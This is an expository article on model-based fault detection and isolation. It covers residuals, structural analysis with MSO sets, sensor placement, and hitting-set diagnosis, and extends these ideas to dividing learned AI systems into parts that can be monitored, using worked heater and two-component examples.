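# Dividing learned AI systems into subsystems for fault detection and monitoring

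## Faults, residuals and the parts of a system

Fault diagnosis is the branch of engineering for working out whether something in a machine has gone wrong and, if so, where. Mechanics and plant operators have always done this by ear and by experience, but automatic diagnosis became possible only with on-line computers. Nyberg and Frisk (2019), in *Model Based Diagnosis of Technical Processes*, date the first research reports on diagnosis using mathematical models to the early 1970s, with chemical plants and aerospace among the earliest applications. Automatic diagnosis has since spread to ordinary machines such as cars, where it can take up more than half of the software in the computers that manage the engine.

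Engineers now ask the same two questions about AI systems that learn their behaviour from data. The makers of such a system did not specify in advance how it works, and it is far from obvious that it has parts in the way an engine does. Engineers take most of their vocabulary for this work from the older field.

### A heater and a thermometer

A *fault* is a departure of some part of a system from the behaviour it should have. In a room with an electric heater and a thermometer, half of the heating element might burn out, or the thermometer might drift and read five degrees low. A *failure* is the resulting wrong behaviour of the whole system, such as a cold room. Usage varies a little. *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management*, the standard glossary of the International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC), describes a fault as an "unpermitted deviation" from the acceptable condition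 and reserves the word failure for a permanent loss of function. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, defines a failure as any event in which a system's service departs from correct service. This wider sense suits software better, since a program can answer one question wrongly and the next one correctly.

Avižienis and colleagues also put a step between fault and failure. A fault causes an error, which is an incorrect state inside the system, and the error may spread outwards and become a failure. Until it causes an error, the fault is dormant, as when a heating element burns out in summer while the heater is off. Anyone who watches only the final output will therefore miss some faults and notice others late.

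*Fault detection* means deciding whether a fault is present. *Fault isolation* means deciding which part is faulty. Papers on AI systems often call isolation "identification", but IFAC uses that word only for working out how large a fault is and how it changes over time. In *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022) use "identification" in the AI sense and give several reasons for wanting more than detection in a self-driving car. Faults differ in severity and call for different responses, designers want to know which component needs work, and a regulator may have to settle who was responsible for an accident.

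The oldest automatic method is to set limits on a measurement, for example by sounding an alarm whenever the room falls below 15 degrees. Isermann writes in *Model-Based Fault Detection and Diagnosis* that such limit checks usually do not allow a diagnosis. With the heater, for example, a very cold night will set off the alarm even if every part works, and half the element can have failed on a mild day without the room getting cold enough to trigger it.

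A better check takes the circumstances into account. Suppose that the heater draws 2,000 watts at its full setting and proportionally less at lower ones, and that every 100 watts keeps the room one degree warmer than the air outside once the temperature has settled. This is a *nominal model*: a description of how the parts behave when they are healthy, which holds whatever the thermometer happens to read. Write *u* for the setting (from 0 to 1), *T* for the outdoor temperature, which we may take as known, and *y* for the thermometer reading. The model predicts a reading of *T* + 20*u*, and the *residual* is the difference between measurement and prediction:

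*r* = *y* − (*T* + 20*u*)

At half setting, with 10 degrees outside, the room should settle at 20. If the thermometer reads 15, the residual is −5 and something is wrong.

In a real room the residual is never exactly zero, because people open doors and instruments are noisy. Engineers therefore set a threshold and raise an alarm only when the residual exceeds it. Lowering the threshold catches smaller faults but causes more false alarms. Even so, a residual can show a fault much more clearly than the raw signals do. Nyberg and Frisk simulate a fault in an actuator (a component that carries out commands, such as the heating element) that starts at seven seconds, grows, and disappears at twelve. The healthy and faulty signals are hard to tell apart when plotted side by side, but the residual stays at zero in the healthy run and is clearly nonzero during the fault.

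The model's accuracy usually limits how well the diagnosis performs, according to Nyberg and Frisk, and building the model is likely to be most of the work. They add that diagnosis needs a better model than control does. A thermostat can use a crude model of the room because it keeps measuring the temperature and correcting for errors. In diagnosis nothing corrects the prediction, so an error in the model looks just like a fault in the machine.

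### One alarm and several suspects

A residual of −5 does not show where the trouble is. Half the element may be dead, the thermometer may read low, or someone may have left a window open, and each would produce the same number. The single check spans the whole chain from setting to thermometer, so it detects a fault anywhere along the chain but cannot isolate it.

Production cars contain a check with the same weakness. The engine computer estimates air flow into the cylinders from the manifold pressure and engine speed, then compares the estimate with an air-flow sensor's reading. A large difference means that one of the three sensors is faulty or that air is leaking between the air-flow sensor and the cylinders. Nyberg and Frisk point out that in this simple form the method can only detect a fault, not identify which one it is.

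One remedy is to duplicate hardware. If two thermometers disagree, one of them is wrong, and a third usually shows which. Aircraft designers accept the cost, weight and space of triple sensors in the inner control loops, where a faulty sensor has to be found and replaced by another immediately. But designers can't duplicate the room or the body of an aircraft, and extra components can also break.

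The other remedy is to add checks that cover different parts. Put a power meter on the heater's cable. The meter adds an equation to the model without adding an unknown quantity, and surplus equations of this sort, which engineers call *analytical redundancy*, are the raw material of checks. Three comparisons are now possible, and a fault in each part upsets a different selection of them:

| Comparison | Element half dead | Power meter wrong | Thermometer wrong | Window open |
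|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meter against setting | fails | fails | passes | passes |
| Thermometer against meter | passes | fails | fails | fails |
| Thermometer against setting | fails | passes | fails | fails |

With half the element dead, the meter reads 500 watts instead of the 1,000 that was set, so the top comparison fails. But the room is as warm as 500 watts should make it, so the thermometer reading is consistent with the meter's. If the meter is at fault instead, the room is at 20 degrees, as the setting implies, and only the comparisons that involve the meter fail. Nyberg and Frisk apply the same logic with algebra. Two sensors should read *y*₁ = 2*u* and *y*₂ = 4*u* + 1 for an actuator signal *u*. Each equation gives a residual, and eliminating *u* between them gives a third, 2*y*₁ − *y*₂ + 1. The third residual does not contain *u*, so an actuator fault cannot affect it.

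The last two columns of the table are identical, so these three checks cannot distinguish a bad thermometer from an open window, however precise the instruments are. A second thermometer would make this possible, because two working thermometers should agree whether or not the window is open. Whether a fault can be isolated thus depends largely on which parts each check covers, and an engineer can often work this out before the machine runs. The table also assumes that only one fault occurs at a time. A thermometer that reads five degrees high would exactly hide the half-dead element from the bottom comparison.

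### Execution faults and functional failures

A *neural network* is a program made up of many small arithmetic units arranged in *layers*. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a stored number called a *weight*, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. The result is the unit's *activation*, which becomes an input to the next layer. Training sets the weights automatically, adjusting them little by little until the network's outputs on a large collection of examples come close to the desired ones. A language model outputs a probability for every possible next *token*, which is a word or fragment of a word.

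A learned system can go wrong in two ways. One is an *execution fault*, in which the hardware or software does not compute what the weights specify. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes several in its Claude models. In late August 2025, engineers deployed a misconfiguration to some servers that occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should rarely appear. Some users who asked a question in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the answer. Around the same time, a change to the code that picks the next token exposed a hidden bug in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip. The bug sometimes excluded the most likely token from consideration.

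In a *functional failure*, the network computes exactly what its weights prescribe, but the result is not what anyone intended. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) mentions a system for telling bears from dogs that turned out to treat snow in the background as critical evidence for a bear. Such a system may well classify a husky in a snowfield as a bear, even though it does every multiplication correctly.

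The difference matters for diagnosis because an execution fault can be checked against a correct result. When Anthropic's engineers reduced the compiler bug to a short piece of test code, the code gave correct results on ordinary processors. This comparison works like a residual, since the same calculation done elsewhere supplies the healthy value. The bear detector would return "bear" again on other hardware, so catching its mistake requires a description of what it should have answered. For a learned component, the National Academies hold that the data are the specification and that this specification "will always be incomplete". Avižienis and colleagues had already recognized that in conventional computing a service can fail because it breaks its specification or because the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for.

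The two kinds of trouble can look alike from the outside, and even execution faults can be hard to diagnose. The first of Anthropic's bugs, which began on 5 August, sent about 0.8% of requests to one model to servers set up for much longer texts. The early complaints were difficult to distinguish from ordinary feedback. A routine change in how the company distributed its traffic then raised the share to 16% in the worst hour of 31 August. By then the other bugs were also active, causing different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, and the reports did not point to any single cause. Anthropic's evaluations had missed the degradation, which the company attributes partly to the model often recovering well from isolated mistakes. Like the lone thermometer, user complaints showed that something was wrong in the system as a whole, but they came late and did not show where the fault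 was.

### Where to divide a learned system

What counts as a part depends on the level of detail. Avižienis and colleagues define a system as a set of interacting components, each of which is itself a system, until any further structure cannot be discerned or is of no interest. People have tried to divide learned AI systems at three levels.

The finest division is within a single network. Candidate parts are whole layers, individual units, or *circuits*, which are groups of units that together carry out one recognisable computation, often across several layers. The parts pass activations to one another. An engineer with access to the network can record every activation, but the recorded values come without an explanation of what they represent.

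Another kind of system is the pipeline, in which several programs, some of them learned, pass results to one another. Antonante and colleagues give a small example from a self-driving car. One module finds obstacles with a camera, another finds them with lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), and a fusion module merges the two lists. The designers chose the boundaries between these modules, and each module outputs a list of objects with their positions, which a person can read and a program can compare.

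At the coarsest level, the parts are agents. An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter. Several agents can share a job, with one planning, another writing the code and a third reviewing it. They exchange messages and files, mostly in ordinary language. The boundaries between agents are easy to see, but a message is much harder to check against a prediction than a temperature is.

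The levels are nested, since the camera module and every agent contain a network with layers. How far down a diagnosis must go depends on who needs it. Nyberg and Frisk note that knowing an electric motor is faulty may not be enough if the repair depends on which part of the motor has failed. Likewise, a car's computer may need only a signal to disregard the camera module, while the engineer who repairs the module needs to find the fault inside it.

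### What a part must offer

Dividing a system into parts helps with diagnosis only if someone can observe the parts' inputs and outputs. Without the power meter, nothing measures what passes between the heating element and the room, so a diagnosis can't tell which of the two is at fault. Antonante and colleagues build their tests around module outputs for this reason. They argue that one can rarely measure directly whether a module is failing, but one can measure its output and check whether it is plausible and consistent with the rest of the system.

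A useful part also has a description of healthy behaviour that does not depend on the behaviour being examined. The description need not come from physics. The air-flow estimate in the car engine is commonly a look-up table, used because the physics is too complicated to write out. But if someone had made the heater's table last winter, when half the element had already failed, the table would record the faulty behaviour as normal and the residual would now be zero.

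Finally, other parts should have only a limited influence on the part being checked, and only through inputs that the check takes into account. Suppose a kettle on the same circuit lowers the voltage. The heater draws less power than its setting implies, the top comparison in the table fails, and the owner replaces a working element. Engineers try to design checks that such disturbances cannot affect, which Nyberg and Frisk call decoupling, but perfect decoupling requires a very good model and usually works for only a few disturbances at once. In learned systems, the shared influence may come from training. Two classifiers trained on similar data can give the same object the same wrong label, and a test that compares them will pass.

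## How structural analysis finds the parts that can be checked

The heater's three checks are easy to find by hand because its model has only a few equations. Models of industrial machines are much larger. *An Efficient Algorithm for Finding Minimal Overconstrained Subsystems for Model-Based Diagnosis* (Krysander, Åslund and Nyberg, 2008) analyses a truck engine model with 126 equations, and a tutorial by Frisk and Krysander (2017) gives 1,000 to 10,000 equations for a cooling system in the Gripen, a Swedish fighter aircraft. For models this large, engineers use *structural analysis*, which considers only which variables appear in each equation and ignores the numbers. This is enough to work out which parts of a machine can be checked, which faults the checks can reveal, and which faults they cannot tell apart.

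The method needs little information, so it suits the early stages of a design. *Sensor Placement for Fault Diagnosis* (Krysander and Frisk, 2008) points out that engineers often choose sensors before they have a reliable model of the machine.

### Equations and unknowns

Take a machine with two components in a row. Component A doubles a known input *u*, and component B adds 3 to the output of A. One sensor measures the output of A and another measures the output of B. Write *x*₁ and *x*₂ for the true outputs and *y*₁ and *y*₂ for the sensor readings. Four equations hold when everything is healthy:

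| Part | Equation | Contains *x*₁ | Contains *x*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component A | *x*₁ = 2*u* | yes | |
| Component B | *x*₂ = *x*₁ + 3 | yes | yes |
| Sensor 1 | *y*₁ = *x*₁ | yes | |
| Sensor 2 | *y*₂ = *x*₂ | | yes |

The two right-hand columns are the *structural model*. The input and the readings have no columns because their values are already known. Papers often draw the same information as a graph, with a dot for each equation, a dot for each unknown, and a line from each equation to every unknown it contains. The structural model leaves out the 2 and the 3, and it would be the same if B squared its input and subtracted 7.

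Each equation belongs to one part of the machine and no longer holds when that part has a fault. In machines that move or heat up, the equations also contain rates of change. Krysander and colleagues describe several ways to enter these in the table. The most compact uses a single column for both a variable and its rate of change.

### Matching and the three parts of a model

To build a check, an engineer must be able to calculate the unknowns from known quantities and have an equation left over. *Matching* assigns each unknown a different equation from which to calculate it. In the example, we can calculate *x*₁ from A's equation and *x*₂ from B's. This leaves both sensor equations, and each provides a check because the calculated value should agree with the sensor reading.

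*Optimal Sensor Placement in Lithium-Ion Battery Pack for Fault Detection and Isolation* (Cheng, D'Arpino and Rizzoni, 2020) matches the equations of a battery cell in the same way. The voltage at the cell's terminals depends on its internal voltage and on the current. The internal voltage depends on the charge, the charge falls as current flows, and the temperature rises with the heat that the current produces. These four equations contain five unknowns, so they have no single solution. Adding a current sensor and a voltage sensor brings the number of equations to six. The current sensor gives the current, which determines the charge, which in turn determines the internal voltage. The voltage sensor gives the terminal voltage. The equation for terminal voltage is left over and serves as a check on all these steps. The temperature equation plays no part in this check, because no sensor measures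 the temperature and no other equation contains it. It can only be used to calculate the temperature.

The cell's model therefore has one part with a spare equation and one part without. The *Dulmage–Mendelsohn decomposition*, published in 1958, divides any structural model by how the number of equations in each part compares with the number of unknowns. It begins with a matching that covers as many unknowns as possible. It then collects the equations left over, the equations that calculate their unknowns, the equations that calculate the unknowns in those, and so on until there are no more to add. These equations form the *overdetermined* part, which has more equations than unknowns and is written *M*⁺ for a model *M*. Tracing similar paths from any unknowns left without an equation gives the *underdetermined* part, which has too few equations to fix its unknowns. The rest of the model is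 *just-determined*, with exactly as many equations as unknowns. The division is the same for every choice of largest matching.

Only faults in the overdetermined part are detectable. Suppose our machine had sensor 1 but not sensor 2, and *u* were 5. A's equation and sensor 1's equation both determine *x*₁, so a fault can make them inconsistent. Only B's equation contains *x*₂, so if B starts adding 1 instead of 3, *x*₂ drops from 13 to 11 and no reading changes. Faults in an underdetermined part are also undetectable, because its equations allow many different values even when every component is healthy.

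Such blind spots can be large. *On the Selection of Calculable Residual Generators for UAV Fault Diagnosis* (Zogopoulos Papaliakos and Kyriakopoulos, 2017) divides a 122-equation model of a fixed-wing drone into an underdetermined part with 26 equations, a just-determined part with 23 and an overdetermined part with 73. The model allows for a fault in 58 of the equations, but only 34 of those are in the overdetermined part. No software can detect the other 24 faults with that set of sensors.

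Dallabona, Blanke and colleagues (2023), in *Fault Diagnosis and Prognosis Capabilities for Wind Turbine Hydraulic Pitch Systems*, studied the hydraulics that adjust the angle of a wind turbine's blades. They found that increased friction in a cylinder looks the same as a change in the external force on it. Sludge can increase this friction until the cylinder gets stuck. The friction and the force appear in the same equation, and no sensor measures the force.

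### The conditions for detection and isolation

Krysander and Frisk express all this in two conditions. Write *e*f for the equation that fault *f* can violate, and *e*g for the equation that fault *g* can violate. Then

*f* is detectable if *e*f lies in *M*⁺

*f* is isolable from *g* if *e*f lies in (*M* without *e*g)⁺

The isolability condition says that an engineer can tell fault *f* from fault *g* if *f* is still detectable after *g*'s equation is deleted. If only *g* has occurred, its equation no longer holds but all the others do, so any check built from those other equations will pass. If such a check fails, *g* alone cannot be the explanation. The engineer therefore needs a check that *f* can make fail and that does not use *g*'s equation.

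Both conditions assume that only one fault occurs at a time and that each fault violates only one equation. The second assumption is not a real restriction, because one can replace a fault that affects several equations with a new unknown and add a single equation that sets this unknown equal to the fault. But no added sensor can separate two faults that violate the same equation. In each of the wind turbine's control valves, for example, friction and a defective electric coil enter the same equation. Dallabona and colleagues could still isolate the valve as the faulty component, which may be all that a repair crew needs.

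### Searching for the smallest checks

An engineer who knows that an equation lies in *M*⁺ still has to find a check that contains it. A single test of the whole overdetermined part would have the same weakness as the heater's single residual, so checks that involve as few equations as possible are better for isolating faults. A set of equations is structurally overdetermined if it has more equations than unknowns. A structurally overdetermined set is minimal, and is called an *MSO set*, if no smaller set inside it is overdetermined. Every MSO set has exactly one more equation than unknowns.

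Krysander and colleagues find these sets by starting with the whole overdetermined part and taking equations away. Each removal lowers the surplus of equations over unknowns by one. The decomposition then discards any equations that can no longer take part in a check, and the procedure repeats until the surplus is one. The A–B machine has four equations and two unknowns, so its surplus is two and a single removal is enough:

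- Without A, the equations for B, sensor 1 and sensor 2 form an MSO set.
- Without sensor 1, the equations for A, B and sensor 2 form an MSO set.
- Without B, sensor 2's equation is the only one that contains *x*₂, so it drops out. A and sensor 1 form an MSO set.
- Without sensor 2, B's equation is the only one that contains *x*₂, so it drops out. A and sensor 1 remain again.

This gives three different MSO sets. One appears twice because B and sensor 2 are useful for checking only when used together. Krysander and colleagues speed up their search by lumping such equations together and treating each lump as one equation, which reduces the truck engine model from 126 equations to 28. Krysander and Frisk prove that two detectable faults can be isolated from each other exactly when their equations belong to different lumps.

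The number of MSO sets can be very large. In the worst case, every equation contains every unknown, and any group with one more equation than there are unknowns is an MSO set. Twenty equations in ten unknowns would then give 167,960 MSO sets, and forty equations in twenty unknowns would give more than 131 billion. But most of the surplus in a real machine comes from its sensors, which cost money, so it tends to stay small even when the model is large. For a fixed surplus *s*, the algorithm's running time grows no faster than *n* to the power *s* + 1.5, where *n* is the number of equations. For the truck engine, which has a surplus of four, Krysander and colleagues found all 1,419 MSO sets in less than half a second on a 1 GHz computer, more than 14,000 times faster than with an earlier algorithm.

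A working diagnosis system needs only a few of these sets. For the drone, Zogopoulos Papaliakos and Kyriakopoulos picked 13 checks that together cover all 34 detectable faults. *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Diagnosis of Industrial Systems* (Mohammadi, Krysander and colleagues, 2025) uses a textbook model of three connected tanks, with 12 equations, 10 unknowns and six possible faults. Three MSO sets are enough to isolate the faults as far as the model's structure allows.

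### From MSO sets to residuals

Turning an MSO set into a residual means setting one equation aside, calculating the unknowns from the rest, and inserting them in the equation set aside. Take the set made up of A, B and sensor 2. A's equation gives *x*₁ = 2*u*, B's then gives *x*₂ = 2*u* + 3, and sensor 2 ought to read the same. The three MSO sets yield

*r*₁ = *y*₁ − 2*u*

*r*₂ = *y*₂ − *y*₁ − 3

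*r*₃ = *y*₂ − 2*u* − 3

A fault can disturb a residual only if the faulty part's equation is in the MSO set behind it. The sets therefore determine the *fault signature* of each part, which is the pattern of residuals that a fault there should disturb:

| Residual | A faulty | B faulty | Sensor 1 faulty | Sensor 2 faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *r*₁ | disturbed | | disturbed | |
| *r*₂ | | disturbed | disturbed | disturbed |
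| *r*₃ | disturbed | disturbed | | disturbed |

With *u* at 5, the healthy readings are 10 and 13. If sensor 1 reads two units too low, the readings are 8 and 13 and the residuals are −2, 2 and 0, which match its column. If B adds 1 instead of 3, the readings are 10 and 11 and the residuals are 0, −2 and −2. The readings are also 10 and 11 if B is healthy and sensor 2 reads two units too low. The two faults have the same signature, and here they also produce the same raw data, so no processing of that data can distinguish them. The isolability condition leads to the same conclusion, because deleting sensor 2's equation shrinks the overdetermined part to A and sensor 1, which leaves out B.

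The residual *r*₃ is the sum of the other two, but it is useful because it is the only one that does not depend on sensor 1. Suppose that *r*₁ is clearly nonzero while *r*₂ stays near zero. A is the most likely cause, but sensor 1 might have a small fault that happens not to show in *r*₂. If *r*₃ is also nonzero, at least one of A, B and sensor 2 must be faulty (diagnosis researchers call such a group a conflict set), so sensor 1 cannot be the only faulty part.

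Eliminating the unknowns is not always this easy. In one small model from Krysander and colleagues, an unknown *x* changes at the rate *u* − *x*², and a sensor reads *y* = *x*². Eliminating *x* gives the check

*ẏ*² − 4*y*(*u* − *y*)² = 0

where *ẏ* is the rate at which the reading changes. The check contains only known signals, as it should, but a computer must first estimate *ẏ* from a noisy series of readings.

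### Where another sensor helps

Separating B from sensor 2 requires an additional equation, which another sensor on *x*₂, with reading *y*₃, provides. The number of MSO sets rises from three to six, and one of the new sets compares the two sensors, giving *r*₄ = *y*₃ − *y*₂. A fault in sensor 2 disturbs this residual, but a fault in B does not. Putting the extra sensor on *x*₁ would also give six MSO sets, but B and sensor 2 would still share a signature, so the number of checks is a poor guide to how well they isolate faults. Krysander and colleagues work through a model with the same structure as this *x*₁ case, in which the two corresponding equations remain lumped together.

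The isolability condition shows why a fault in B could not be isolated from a fault in sensor 2. The fault in B was undetectable before we installed sensor 2, and deleting sensor 2's equation makes it undetectable again. By the same argument, any fault that becomes detectable only through one new sensor is indistinguishable from a fault in that sensor.

Adding a sensor can make a fault detectable but leave it indistinguishable from a fault in the new sensor. Cheng and colleagues found this in a single battery cell. With sensors for only the cell's own current and voltage, an external short circuit is undetectable. Adding a sensor for the current through the load makes it detectable, because during a short circuit the cell delivers more current than the load receives. But a load sensor that reads too low produces the same discrepancy. Adding a temperature sensor does not separate the two faults,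 but adding a second load-current sensor does. Similarly, in the wind turbine, measuring the external force on the cylinder would make the friction fault detectable, but Dallabona and colleagues show that it could not be isolated from a fault in the force sensor. The force sensor would also be too expensive.

Sometimes the layout of the machine provides the extra comparison without an added sensor. Cheng and colleagues also studied packs of modules connected in series, each containing several cells in parallel. In a pack with three or more modules, every fault they consider can be isolated without a load-current sensor, provided each cell has a sensor for current or temperature. The same load current runs through every module, which gives additional equations that replace the missing measurement.

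For larger machines, a computer can choose the sensors. Krysander and Frisk demonstrate this on a system with five unknowns and four possible faults. A known input drives *x*₅, which feeds *x*₃ and *x*₄. These feed *x*₂, which feeds *x*₁. Without sensors, there are as many equations as unknowns, so no fault is detectable. A sensor detects faults at the variable it measures and upstream of it. A sensor on *x*₃, *x*₂ or *x*₁ therefore detects a fault at *x*₃, and a sensor on *x*₄, *x*₂ or *x*₁ detects a fault at *x*₄. Any set of sensors that detects both of these faults also detects a fault at *x*₅, which is upstream of both. The minimal sets that detect all four faults are *x*₁ alone, *x*₂ alone, or *x*₃ and *x*₄ together.

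Isolating the faults as far as possible takes two sensors, for example on *x*₁ and *x*₃. If faults in the sensors themselves must also be isolable, it takes three, for example two on *x*₁ and one on *x*₃. Finding the smallest selection that includes something from every list can take impractically long in the worst case. Here the difficulty depends mainly on the number of possible sensor locations and much less on the number of equations.

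The analysis can also reduce the number of sensors needed. Dallabona and colleagues began with 13 sensors on the turbine's three cylinders, their valves and the shared oil supply. Six were enough for the same detection and isolation: one for the position of each piston and one for the pressure in one chamber of each cylinder. Free software, such as the Python package Fault Diagnosis Toolbox, can do these calculations. *A Toolbox for Analysis and Design of Model Based Diagnosis Systems* (Frisk, Krysander and Jung, 2017) describes an earlier Matlab version, which covers every step from the model to program code for the residuals.

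### Why practice falls short of the structure

Structural results describe the best case, and they hold for *generic* equations, that is, for all but exceptional values of the numbers in them. As Benveniste, Caillaud and Malandain (2020) note in *The Mathematical Foundations of Physical Systems Modeling Languages*, structural methods cope better with large models but are valid only outside these exceptional values. A small case shows what can go wrong. Suppose three sensors should read

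*y*₁ = *x*₁ + *x*₂

*y*₂ = 2*x*₁ + 2*x*₂

*y*₃ = *x*₁ + 3*x*₂

There are three equations, each containing the same two unknowns. The only check they allow is whether *y*₂ is twice *y*₁, so a fault in the third sensor cannot be detected. Structural analysis wrongly classifies all three sensor faults as detectable because it considers only which unknowns appear in each equation. *Sensor Placement for Fault Isolation in Linear Differential-Algebraic Systems* (Frisk, Krysander and Åslund, 2009) avoids such errors by working with the equations themselves, though its method covers only linear models.

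Changing the second sensor's reading slightly, to 2*x*₁ + 2.1*x*₂, removes the exception but does little good. The three equations then yield the residual *y*₃ + 39*y*₁ − 20*y*₂, which covers all three sensors, but an error of 0.1 in *y*₁ shifts it by 3.9. Noise of that size would hide a drift of one unit in the third sensor, which shifts the residual by only 1.

In a structural model, an equation can be used to calculate any unknown it contains, but some real equations work in only one direction. If B squared its input, we could calculate *x*₂ from *x*₁ but not the reverse, because 9 is the square of both 3 and −3. Some matchings that the structure permits would then be useless. Other matchings contain loops, which require solving several equations at once. Rates of change also cause difficulties, because differentiating a reading amplifies its noise, and integrating it adds up any constant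 error until the result is worthless. The battery check above requires integrating the measured current and knowing the initial charge.

Zogopoulos Papaliakos and Kyriakopoulos therefore give each step of a calculation a penalty and look for the workable residual with the lowest penalty in each MSO set. One of the residuals with the lowest penalties uses three equations to compare the drone's northward speed, measured by its satellite receiver, with the rate of change of its measured position. Another residual uses 28 equations, eight of which the computer must solve simultaneously.

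Even a residual that is easy to calculate may respond too weakly to a fault. Dallabona and colleagues stress that sensitivity is not a structural property. In their turbine model the stiffness of the oil is uncertain by 40% and the friction coefficients by 80%. In simplified form, they show that a fault is sure to stand out only if

size of fault > (effect of parameter errors + effect of disturbances) / sensitivity to the fault

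where both effects are the largest shifts they can cause in the residual, and the sensitivity is the shift per unit of fault. Such worst-case limits are often too cautious, as they acknowledge, because the largest possible effects depend on how the machine is running.

Thresholds can also make the alarms differ from a fault's signature. Suppose each reading of the A–B machine may be off by up to 0.5 in normal use. The residuals *r*₁ and *r*₃ contain one reading each, so they need thresholds of 0.5, but *r*₂ contains both readings and needs a threshold of 1. If sensor 1 drifts by 0.8, *r*₁ can exceed its threshold while *r*₂ stays below its own. Only *r*₁ then raises an alarm, and this pattern matches no column of the signature table.

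Engineers can instead set a threshold based on how many false alarms they will accept. Mohammadi and colleagues, who calculate their residuals with neural networks, set it at about 2.6 standard deviations for a 1% false-alarm rate, assuming the errors are normally distributed. At that rate, one check per second would still produce around 36 false alarms an hour. For isolation, Mohammadi and colleagues consider a false alarm more harmful than a missed fault. A missed fault leaves all the possible explanations on the list, but a false alarm can remove the correct one.

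## From failed checks to the faulty part

Suppose the A–B machine runs with *u* at 5 and the sensors read 12 and 13. A healthy machine would give 10 and 13. The residual *r*₁ is 2, *r*₂ is −2 and *r*₃ is 0, so two checks fail and one passes. Only sensor 1 has this pattern in the signature table, and an engineer who follows the table will replace that sensor.

That is probably the right repair, but the readings do not prove it. A might really be producing 12 instead of 10 while B adds 1 instead of 3, in which case both sensors are correct. The signature table has no column for this case because it lists one fault at a time.

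### Conflict sets and hitting sets

*A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (Reiter, 1987) gives a method that keeps such explanations under consideration. It starts with a description of how each component behaves when it is normal. If the readings contradict the description when we assume that every component is normal, we have to drop that assumption for some components. A diagnosis is a set of components for which dropping the assumption removes the contradiction. Reiter also requires the set to be minimal, meaning that no smaller set inside it would do. Without this principle of parsimony, one could explain almost any reading by declaring the whole machine broken. The approach, called *consistency-based diagnosis*, needs neither a list of the ways parts break nor a record of past failures.

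Four parts can be healthy or faulty in 16 combinations, and 30 parts in more than a billion, so testing every combination soon takes too long. Reiter instead uses conflict sets, an idea he takes from Johan de Kleer. A conflict set is a set of parts that cannot all be normal. Each failed check gives one, made up of the parts whose equations went into the check. Here *r*₁ gives {A, sensor 1} and *r*₂ gives {B, sensor 1, sensor 2}. A *hitting set* includes at least one member of every conflict set, and Reiter proves that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal hitting sets.

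In *Diagnosing Multiple Faults*, de Kleer and Williams (1987) build up these sets one conflict at a time. Before any check fails, the only candidate is the empty set, which means that nothing is broken. The failure of *r*₁ replaces it with {A} and {sensor 1}. When *r*₂ fails as well, {sensor 1} survives because it already contains a member of the new conflict set. {A} does not, so it has to grow to {A, B}, {A, sensor 1} or {A, sensor 2}. Of these, {A, sensor 1} drops out because sensor 1 is enough by itself. Three diagnoses remain:

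| Diagnosis | True *x*₁ | True *x*₂ | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| {sensor 1} | 10 | 13 | Sensor 1 reads two units too high |
| {A, B} | 12 | 13 | A's output is two units too high and B adds 1 instead of 3 |
| {A, sensor 2} | 12 | 15 | A's output is two units too high and sensor 2 reads two units too low |

Larger sets of faulty parts are also possible, but each contains one of these three. Altogether, 11 of the 15 possible combinations of faulty parts fit the readings. The other four are A alone, B alone, sensor 2 alone, and B with sensor 2.

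The number of wrong outputs doesn't reliably indicate the number of faults. Reiter's main example is a circuit of five logic gates that adds three binary digits. Given 1, 0 and 1, it should return a sum digit of 0 and a carry digit of 1, but it returns 1 and 0. Both outputs are wrong, but a single faulty gate that feeds both can be responsible. The other two diagnoses each require two faulty gates, the one that produces the sum digit and one of two on the way to the carry digit.

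When several diagnoses remain, another measurement can narrow them down. De Kleer and Williams choose the measurement that would leave the least uncertainty on average, given how often each component fails. In the A–B machine, a second sensor on A's output would help. If it reads 10, sensor 1 is probably faulty. If it reads 12, A is probably faulty, along with B or sensor 2.

The result also depends on which checks the computer evaluates. Suppose the readings had been 12 and 14. Then *r*₁ is 2, *r*₂ is −1 and *r*₃ is 1, so all three checks fail. The conflict set from *r*₃ is {A, B, sensor 2}, which leaves out sensor 1, and no single fault can explain the readings. Although *r*₃ is the sum of *r*₁ and *r*₂, a computer that evaluated only those two would have accepted sensor 1 as a sufficient explanation. *BRIDGE* (Travé-Massuyès and Escobet, 2019) gives the general rule that a check derived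 from others is superfluous only if it passes whenever they all pass and also covers every part that they cover.

### What a passed check shows

With readings of 12 and 13, the logical method leaves three diagnoses where the signature table left one. They differ because *r*₃ passed. Signature matching therefore clears A, B and sensor 2, since a fault in any of them should have disturbed *r*₃, while the logical method doesn't treat a passed check as evidence that anything is healthy. Cordier, Dague and colleagues, in *A comparative analysis of AI and control theory approaches to model-based diagnosis*, call the assumption behind signature matching *exoneration* and note that control engineers usually make it implicitly. It requires that a faulty component disturbs every check that covers it, and that the effects of several faults never cancel out.

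Their example is a circuit in which three multipliers feed two adders, with the middle multiplier feeding both. Each adder should return 12, but both return 10, so the check on each output fails. A third check, which compares the two outputs without depending on the middle multiplier, passes. Signature matching gives one diagnosis, the middle multiplier. Without exoneration there are five: the middle multiplier and four pairs of faults, each with one fault on either side of the circuit. One of these pairs is the two adders, which is plausible because adders of the same make could share a defect that makes both outputs too low by two.

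If the second adder returns 14 instead, all three checks fail. There is then no passed check to clear any component, so both methods give the same eight pairs of faulty components.

A check can also miss a single fault. If A squared its input instead of doubling it, *r*₁ would be 15 when *u* is 5 but zero when *u* is 2. Thresholds can hide a fault too. When sensor 1 drifted by 0.8 in the earlier example, only *r*₁ exceeded its threshold. Strict exoneration would then clear the whole machine, because *r*₂ passing clears B and both sensors, and *r*₃ passing clears A. The logical method uses only the failed check and keeps A and sensor 1 as suspects. Cordier and colleagues note that, in practice, control engineers generally look for the nearest signature, not an exact match. Here the signatures of A and sensor 1 are equally near.

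Ignoring passed checks does not protect against false alarms. If A is faulty and noise makes *r*₂ fail too, the conflict set from *r*₂ leaves out A, and the logical method discards the correct diagnosis. Cordier and colleagues acknowledge that the logical tradition had no equivalent of noise. Control engineers handle noise with statistical tests before they compare any signatures.

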